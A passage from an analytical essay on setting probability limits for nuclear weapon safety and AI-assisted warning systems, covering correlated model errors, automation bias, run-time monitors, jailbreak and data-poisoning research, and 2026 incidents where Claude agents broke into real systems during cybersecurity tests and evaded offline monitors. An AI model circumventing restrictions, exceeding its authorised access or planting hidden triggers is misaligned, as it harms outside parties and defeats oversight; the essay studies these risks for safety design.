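*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found strongly correlated errors among 15 small models on estimation questions. An audit flagged 5.5 per cent of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them made little difference, so faulty reference answers probably aren't the whole explanation.

Computer programs allow a cleaner test because testers can run them. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) adapted the Knight–Leveson experiment, using 12 language models in place of students. The models wrote programs for 224 problems, and human-written programs supplied the correct outputs. Taking the majority answer of five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, only 44 per cent of the gain expected if failures were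 independent. When all five programs came from the same model, the share fell to 24 per cent. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, which is a concern for a system that matters most in a crisis.

In this study, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, contrary to the trend in the 2025 studies. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) also found almost no correlation between the errors of its two best models, Claude and Gemini, over 62 tasks. The dependence between models' errors evidently varies with the task and the pair of models, so a developer has to measure it for each system.

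If there are more than two models, measuring how often each pair fails together isn't enough to predict how often all of them will. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2 per cent), whereas a calculation from the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3 per cent. Seventeen is a small number, and the answer key may be wrong for some of those problems. But when every model is wrong, no vote or rule for choosing among their answers can give the right one.

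### Why separate models make the same mistakes

Companies train their models on much of the same public text, use similar methods and compete on the same tests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore says that different vendor names are weak evidence that models are independent.

Developers also train "student" models on the output of "teacher" models, a practice called distillation. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes it as one of the most widely used techniques in language-model development, and explains how it can pass on traits that developers didn't intend. If both models start from the same base model, the student can pick up the teacher's preferences, or even its misalignment, even after developers filter the training data to remove every sign of them.

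Nobody has established how much each cause contributes. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three small models with the same method, and the correlation between their errors fell slightly instead of rising. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions, and that the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

Warning classifiers might have even more in common than language models do. No one has recordings of a large nuclear attack, so rival developers would have to rely on simulated attacks, perhaps from the same simulator. An unrealistic assumption in that simulator would then affect every classifier.

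Combining sensors that take different physical measurements is more promising than combining classifiers from different companies. Sunlight on clouds may fool two infrared classifiers, but it doesn't produce a radar echo. But much of that benefit disappears if one language model summarises the infrared and radar reports for the officer, because an error in the summary can misrepresent both.

### The officer as a safeguard

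In the formula for the warning chain, *h* is the chance that people order a launch after a false alarm that the other sensors have not contradicted. The example set *h* at one in a thousand. An officer who sees the classifier's output before deciding is not an independent check on it. Experiments give some idea of how much such advice sways people.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They could then change their answer after seeing a recommendation that was sometimes wrong and was supposedly from an AI or a human analyst.

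In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

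If officers accepted false alarms at the cadets' rate, *h* would be 83 times the figure in the example. The cadets' true rate of final errors was probably higher than 8.3 per cent, because that figure counts only people who changed their answer, not those who were already wrong and stayed wrong. Cadets got only 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, with no time limit. But identifying aircraft in a survey is very different from deciding whether to start a nuclear war, and leaders might demand much more evidence.

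The experiment also suggests that *h* depends on the classifier's reputation. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing, but in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

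Officers may scrutinize a classifier's alarms less as the classifier improves. Suppose developers cut its false-alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, but officers come to accept 40 per cent of its false alarms instead of 8 per cent. The rate of accepted false alarms falls only by half, from 8 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000, even though the classifier produces a tenth as many false alarms.

Other experiments give conflicting results about which way people err. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants made simulated decisions about lethal force, and random advice from a robot reduced their accuracy by about 20 per cent in each of two experiments. They were less willing to reverse a judgement that someone was a civilian ally than one that someone was an enemy. This is mildly reassuring about false alarms because it suggests that people resist bad advice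 to attack more than bad advice to hold back.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) studied 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a replica of a real targeting system. Participants tended to distrust the AI, especially when a strike risked heavy collateral damage, and explanations of its recommendations reduced this distrust, according to the abstract reprinted in *AI for Military Support* by the security writer Schneier (2026). Distrust lowers the risk from a false alarm, but an officer who dismisses the classifier's warnings may also dismiss a real one.

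A second officer may not help as much as expected. The Modern War Institute describes NASA experiments in which flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, these crews followed them more often than crews with paper checklists did, and talked less to each other before deciding.

None of these experiments could confirm a value of *h* as low as one in a thousand. By the zero-failure bound, confirming that value would require presenting people with 3,000 independent false alarms, under conditions close enough to a real crisis, without anyone accepting one.

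### Limiting what the learned part can cause

Engineers can avoid most of these estimates by putting a simple, non-learned device between the learned part and any harm it could cause. Aviation engineers call this run-time assurance. The learned part controls the aircraft while a monitor checks that the aircraft is within safe limits. If the aircraft is about to leave them, the monitor switches control to a simple backup.

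Take an invented unmanned aircraft with a learned pilot that must never cross a certain boundary. A separate device measures the aircraft's position and turns it back if it gets too close. Let *a* be the chance that the pilot tries to cross during a flight, and *d* the chance that the device fails to stop it when it does:

P(crossing) = *a* × *d*

If nobody can establish *a*, engineers can assume the worst and set it to 1. The chance of a crossing is then at most *d*, so the aircraft meets a limit of one in a million per flight if the device does. Engineers can support that figure for the device with physical arguments and established methods. They can also retrain the pilot every month without repeating that work, provided the device can stop every kind of approach the aircraft is capable of.

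A strong link limits a weapon's electronics in a similar way. In principle, it would also block a machine-learning component in those electronics, as long as the component doesn't have the link's code and can't obtain it.

It is tempting to take credit for the learned part as well, by multiplying its failure rate by the device's average failure rate. This brings back the problem of dependence, since the device may fail on exactly the flights where the pilot does. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way around it for devices so simple that they may have no design faults at all. Let *p*_A be the chance that the complex part fails on a given occasion, and *p*_B the chance that the simple device has any fault that could ever matter. Then

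P(both fail) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B

If the device has no fault, it always works. If it has one, at worst it fails every time the complex part does. The probability that the device has a fault can be multiplied by the probability that the complex part fails, because whether the device has a fault was settled when engineers built it and doesn't depend on what the complex part does on a particular day. If both probabilities are one in a thousand, the probability that both parts fail together is at most one in a million.

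The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems for shutting down its reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software and was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The other is hard-wired and much simpler. The result does not cover failures from worn-out parts, which engineers must count separately. Also, *p*_B is a degree of belief that no test can measure directly. The history of weapon safety arguments suggests that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault is optimistic. If the chance is 1 in 100, the bound rises to 1 in 100,000.

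### What the device must detect

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) requires that the monitor detect every failure of the learned part under all operating conditions and that no such failure disable the monitor.

For the unmanned aircraft, the device needs only the aircraft's position and speed and enough time to act, not the pilot's reason for flying towards the boundary. If the aircraft flies at 50 metres a second and takes five seconds to turn away, the device must act at least 250 metres before the boundary. Its position data must come from its own source. If it shares a satellite receiver with the pilot, one false position can send the aircraft over the boundary and make the device report that the aircraft is still inside.

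This works because engineers can define the forbidden event in measurable terms and because turning back is safe. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) explains that when engineers have only examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, the monitor must predict from those examples whether a new input is safe. The monitor is then solving much the same problem as the system it monitors. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022) tested several monitors for learned components used to find a safe place for a drone to land, and concluded that the monitors were not yet robust enough to ensure safety.

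Advice to a commander lacks both features that make the aircraft manageable. To detect a false warning, the device would have to determine whether missiles were coming, which is the classifier's own task. It could reject physically impossible reports, but a false alarm may be plausible. A summary of intelligence reports can mislead an officer by what it leaves out, even if every sentence in it is true.

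A device that screens warnings also has no safe state to switch to. A reactor can shut down when a reading is doubtful, losing some electricity, but a device that blocks a doubtful warning may be hiding a real attack. If it passes the warning on with a note of caution, the decision returns to the officer, and *h* is as uncertain as before.

Designers can still use such a device to limit what the software does directly. They could leave a warning classifier electrically unconnected to the launch system, or let its output reach only a display. This would prevent the classifier from sending a launch signal, but it wouldn't limit the chance that a president believes a false warning and orders a launch.

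## Deliberate acts and where a probability limit stops applying

The failure probabilities so far describe accidents and unplanned inputs. They don't apply when someone deliberately chooses inputs or conditions to make a weapon detonate or a warning system raise a false alarm.

A fuel fire burns at much the same temperature even if designers fit a better capacitor, so engineers can test parts in fires now and expect future fires to behave the same way. An opponent, however, can study the design, attack its weakest part, and switch to another once designers have strengthened the first.

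### One bad input in a billion

Suppose a device works correctly on all but one of a billion possible inputs. If it receives one random input a day, it will fail on average once every 2.7 million years. An opponent who knows the bad input and can supply it will make the device fail on the first attempt.

Let *w*ᵢ be how often each kind of input *i* turns up by chance, and *p*ᵢ the chance that the device fails on it. Then

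P(failure, random input) = sum of all *w*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ

P(failure, informed opponent) = the largest *p*ᵢ

For this device, the first formula gives one in a billion and the second gives 1. The second formula does not include the frequencies *w*ᵢ, which made the bad input harmless in the first.

An opponent who doesn't know the bad input may be able to find it. With a copy of the device and a million trials a second, the search takes at most 17 minutes. If the opponent has no copy and the device locks after one wrong input, the chance is back to one in a billion. The risk depends on what the opponent knows, what they have access to and how many inputs they can try, and engineers can't measure any of these by testing the device.

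Repairs also reduce the two risks by different amounts. Suppose the device has a second bad input, on which it fails half the time. Fixing the first cuts the random failure rate by two-thirds, but an informed opponent can still use the second and succeed half the time.

The designers of strong links, the coded switches in modern weapons, choose patterns that accidents are unlikely to imitate. But the pattern is usually fixed and unclassified, as Mueller, Spray and Cooper explain in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (1992), so it gives no protection against someone, such as a technician, who has looked it up and can reach the right wires.

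The lock that stops unauthorised use, called a permissive action link, needs a secret code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for all land-based nuclear weapons in NATO. A 1975 paper by Stevens and Marvin Gustavson of the Livermore laboratory, which Stevens reprints, traces the first of them to a switch that designers had already shown to be feasible for safety. Similar hardware could serve for safety or for preventing unauthorised use, but only the lock depended on keeping a secret.

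### How the nuclear programme treated deliberate acts

In 1957 the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project listed sabotage among the causes that its overall goal of 1 in 10 million per weapon lifetime had to cover. But when its analysts divided that total among the warhead and other equipment, they discussed only human error and component failure, and they never stated how much of it they allowed for sabotage.

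Four years later Sandia Corporation treated deliberate unauthorised acts as a separate class of hazard. Its examples included a crew acting on faulty local intelligence, a psychotic act, enemy sabotage, and the seizure of weapons stationed with allied forces. Most existing safeguards were measures against honest mistakes, and the company warned that they might work less well against someone who wanted the weapon to detonate. For example, a person determined to operate a switch can get past a seal that prevents accidental contact from moving it.

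When engineers began developing better locks in 1963, they had no performance specification because nobody had defined the threats. Sandia set up a "counter-effort" division to attack its own designs, a practice its staff called blackhatting. It also hired the Stanford Research Institute and a small local company, because people who had spent their careers on nuclear weapons might all overlook the same weakness. An attack team can show that a lock is weak, but if it fails to break one, a cleverer team with more time might still succeed.

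Walske's 1968 limits covered only component malfunctions, so they avoided the problem of deliberate acts. The problem came up again the following year, in the study of acceptable plutonium risk that Stevens had commissioned. The study group was considering a weapon that would blow itself up, without a nuclear yield, in a severe accident or if someone tried to bypass its lock. To estimate how often such a weapon would scatter plutonium, the group would have needed to know how often people would tamper with it, and some might do so in order to scatter the plutonium. Stevens recalls that deliberate unauthorised acts proved "especially troublesome" and led to the end of the work.

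The Defense Department's later rules treat the two kinds of risk separately. Its *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Standards, Policy, and Criteria* (1996) sets four standards, none of which contains a number. The first covers weapons in accidents, the second deliberate arming or launch without proper orders, the third inadvertent arming or launch, and the fourth security. The first three require "positive measures to prevent" the event, and the fourth requires such measures to ensure adequate security. Another department document, *The DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Elements* (1996), acknowledges that positive measures give no absolute assurance against an unauthorised act.

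Analysts also study inadvertent and unauthorised launches separately, as the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996) sets out. They usually use a fault tree or a probabilistic risk assessment for an inadvertent launch, whereas for an unauthorised launch they look for weaknesses that a person could exploit. The safety groups use probabilistic risk assessments to judge compliance with the standards on accidents and inadvertent acts, but not with the standard on deliberate acts.

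The separation isn't complete, because the department allows an analysis of unauthorised launch to be quantitative and expects it to help officials judge how likely such a launch is. But it restricts these reports to people with a strict need to know. Publishing how a person might defeat a switch could help someone do it, a risk that doesn't arise from publishing how a fire might defeat it.

### Jack Howard's letter

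Even if accidents and deliberate acts are different problems, designers still have to decide whether one device should deal with both. This question divided the weapons laboratories after the Palomares crash of 1966. An Air Force committee under the physicist Edward Teller proposed fitting bombs with a mechanical safing device, which prevents a nuclear yield until the weapon is meant to work. That December, Marvin Martin of the Livermore laboratory put forward a design that Stevens describes as a proposal for both safety and use control.

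Sandia Corporation pointed out in 1961 that some mechanical devices could prevent a nuclear yield even if every detonator fired correctly. Designers of a weapon with such a device would need to protect only that device. It could prevent a nuclear detonation whether a fire had damaged the electrical system or a saboteur had bypassed it.

Jack Howard, who had chaired the Military Liaison Committee before Walske and was by then back at Sandia, wrote to Teller on 10 March 1967. He agreed that better safety deserved study, but urged careful thought before abandoning the policy of keeping safety and use-control requirements separate. A coded switch could serve either purpose, but he argued that necessary safety features should stay in place when commanders released weapons from control.

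An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a single lock provides both kinds of protection. With the lock closed, the weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of detonating in an accident, and with it open, a 1 in 1,000 chance. If 5 per cent of accidents happen while the lock is open, the average is

0.95 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.05 × 10⁻³ ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁵

This is 51 times the accident limit. Five per cent may also be too low, because commanders would be most likely to open the locks in a crisis, when they would be moving and flying more weapons.

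Howard also had practical objections. Each extra component in the firing path could stop the weapon from working, and he thought designers might already have added so many that they were becoming counterproductive. If a warhead needed more protection on the road than in its silo, designers could put the protective device on the shipping container, which would avoid making the missile heavier and less reliable.

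The disagreement continued until at least 1997, when John Foster, a former Pentagon research chief, repeated his preference for mechanical safing in a speech at Sandia. Stevens still considered the letter relevant when he wrote his history. The Defense Department's 1996 rules take a middle position. Officials must consider how a decision about safety, security or use control affects the other two, and use control must not make a weapon less safe. Howard's argument is convincing against a lock whose release removes the accident protection, but it doesn't rule out a mechanical device that stays in place until the weapon is on its way to the target.

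### The dispute over terrorism risk

Analysts of terrorism had a similar argument forty years later. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of biological attacks with an event tree, a diagram that follows an attack through its stages and gives each branch a probability. Some branches were choices made by the terrorists, and experts supplied the probabilities for those.

A committee of the US National Research Council criticised this in its 2008 report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. Terrorists take defences into account when choosing their methods, so a probability fixed in advance can become wrong as soon as the government acts on it. The committee advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected its faults, and to explore models that treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries pursuing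 their own aims.

Ezell, Bennett, von Winterfeldt and colleagues defended probabilistic methods in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They held that a probability can express what a defender believes about an attacker, even if it isn't based on a stable frequency. They also thought no single method was likely to be enough. Brown and Cox replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that even well-calibrated experts can mislead a government, because attackers may act on information the experts don't have.

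The main alternative is game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. Suppose one patrol can guard either of two stores. An attack on an unguarded store does 100 units of damage at store A and 50 at store B. Attacks on a guarded store fail. In the past, nine attacks in ten were on A.

An analyst who treats that record as a fixed probability will always guard A and expect an average loss of 0.1 × 50 = 5 units per attack. Once the attackers notice, they will all go to B, and the loss will be 50. If the patrol instead picks A at random two-thirds of the time, the average loss per attack is

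- on store A: 1/3 × 100 ≈ 33
- on store B: 2/3 × 50 ≈ 33

The attackers can't do better by switching, so a loss of 33 holds however they respond, even though it looks worse than the 5 that the analyst promised.

The guarantee covers only the attacks in the model. If the analyst forgot a third store, the attackers can go there. The calculation also gives the loss per attack, not how often attacks will happen. Stevens's definition of use control is similarly conditional, as it is the chance that an adversary could produce a nuclear detonation once physical security has failed.

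The defenders of probability are right that a government with a limited budget needs some judgement of how likely each kind of attack is when it decides which deserves more money. But that judgement describes the government's beliefs at a particular time, so it can't serve as a limit like Walske's, which a design is supposed to keep meeting for thirty years.

### Chosen inputs and poisoned data

A learned classifier that errs once in a billion inputs resembles the invented device, except that its developers don't know which inputs cause the errors. Its average error rate measures how often it errs on ordinary inputs, but an opponent might search for those rare inputs to hide a real attack, provoke a false alarm, or set off so many false alarms that officers stop paying attention.

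Language models still have many such exceptions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the models as vulnerable to "jailbreaks", inputs that trick a model into complying with harmful requests. Developers look for these weaknesses before release by attacking their own models, a practice called red-teaming, but it regularly misses failures.

Defences have improved. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tested attacks on models that mark other models' answers. The attacks succeeded 73.8 per cent of the time against the most vulnerable marker, but 19.3 per cent of the time against a committee of seven different models. In a separate test of attacks on AI agents, a defence cut the average success rate from 53.7 to 12.4 per cent.

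These figures look like failure probabilities, but they apply to the attacks that the researchers tried. An opponent can also try again. If each attempt independently has a 19.3 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.193)¹⁰ ≈ 0.88

Attempts are rarely independent, because some attacks always fail and others, once found, work nearly every time. A success rate is still useful for comparing defences, but multiplying it by an expected number of attacks does not give a valid annual risk.

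An opponent who can influence the training data may not need to search for a weakness, because poisoned data can teach a model to behave normally except when a particular trigger appears. Suppose the trigger occurs by chance in one ordinary input in a billion. Three million random tests then have only a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. The developer will almost certainly see no failures and calculate an upper bound of one in a million on the failure probability, even though the person who planted the trigger can make the model fail at will.

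The poisoned share of the data can be tiny. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute used about 250 poisoned documents to plant a simple hidden behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The same number was enough for the largest model as for the smallest, even though the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much data. The behaviour they tested was fairly harmless, and a subtler one might need more documents. Still, a developer can't assume that adding more clean data will protect a model from poisoning.

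Finding planted behaviour is also difficult. In experiments on hidden triggers, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports about 99 per cent success in generating adversarial inputs but only about 17 per cent recall in detecting them, which means that detection missed about five in six.

Some safety arguments hold even when an opponent chooses the inputs. If developers prove that a small network never raises an alarm below a certain brightness, an opponent can't find an exception among the inputs the proof covers. Developers can also show that a simple device keeps an aircraft inside a boundary even if its machine-learning pilot steers toward it, so fooling the pilot won't get the aircraft across. The opponent must attack something else, such as the sensor that measures the brightness or position.

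### A model that works around a restriction

An AI agent may also cause harm that nobody wanted and that was not an accident in the usual sense. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model's task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

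In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Several earlier attempts had failed, and each time the model had looked for another way. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional company's name. An internal research model wrongly concluded that it was using a copy of the entire internet, then stopped when it realised its mistake. When Anthropic reran that case from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

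Anthropic disclosed the first three cases in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it regarded them as closer to operational failures, since the models had repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated. By September it had concluded that the models were misaligned, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

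Some of the evidence came from rerunning the Mythos 5 case with altered information. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous.

In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it again took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

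Anthropic found no sign that these models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. But like an opponent, they responded to an obstacle by looking for a way around it. The runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Suppose a barrier stops 99 per cent of attempts, and an agent makes 300 different attempts over a long task. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

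### Whether a frequency can describe such conduct

Anthropic published enough figures to calculate a rate in several ways. It expanded its initial search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other cases as severe. It also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. The first two rates below use Anthropic's counts.

| What counts as one opportunity | Result | Rate |
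|---|---|---|
| Any transcript in the wider search | 4 incidents in 481 million | 1 in 120 million |
| A cybersecurity test that might have allowed internet access, in the first search | 3 incidents in 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| The simulated incident, with Mythos 5 | Severely harmful action | About 8 in 10 |
| The simulated incident, with Claude Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 | Harmful behaviour | About 3 in 10 |

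The first rate would easily meet a limit of one in a million per transcript, and the third would exceed it by a factor of 800,000. Each may be accurate for its own exposure unit. In nearly all of the 481 million transcripts, the model had no occasion to do anything of the kind, so the first rate mainly reflects how rare such occasions were.

Developers can run a particular model from the same point thousands of times and measure how often it misbehaves in that situation. No one can do that with a human saboteur, so in this respect a frequency describes a model's misconduct better than it describes terrorism.

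To turn such a rate into a limit per year, developers also need to know how often the model will meet situations like that one. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal misconduct this severe, partly because the company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution. The number of dangerous situations also depends on the model. A more capable agent can find a way around a restriction where an earlier one would have given up, so it may have more opportunities to cause harm on the same computer network.

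The rates measured in simulation are also uncertain. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their environment was simulated, which was true. They might behave better on real systems, or they might describe a real system as simulated, as Mythos 5 did. Because models can recognise tests, it is harder to tell which.

A second safeguard may fail for the same reason as the model. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the three main incidents, the new live ones, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. But an offline monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model had described the environment there as simulated.

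For a system that must meet a strict limit, it is safer to assume that a capable agent will try every route it can reach, and to rely on barriers that hold even if it does. Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Isolation has to cover information as well as wiring, because an AI agent working on a weapon's electronics might find a strong link's pattern in a technical manual.
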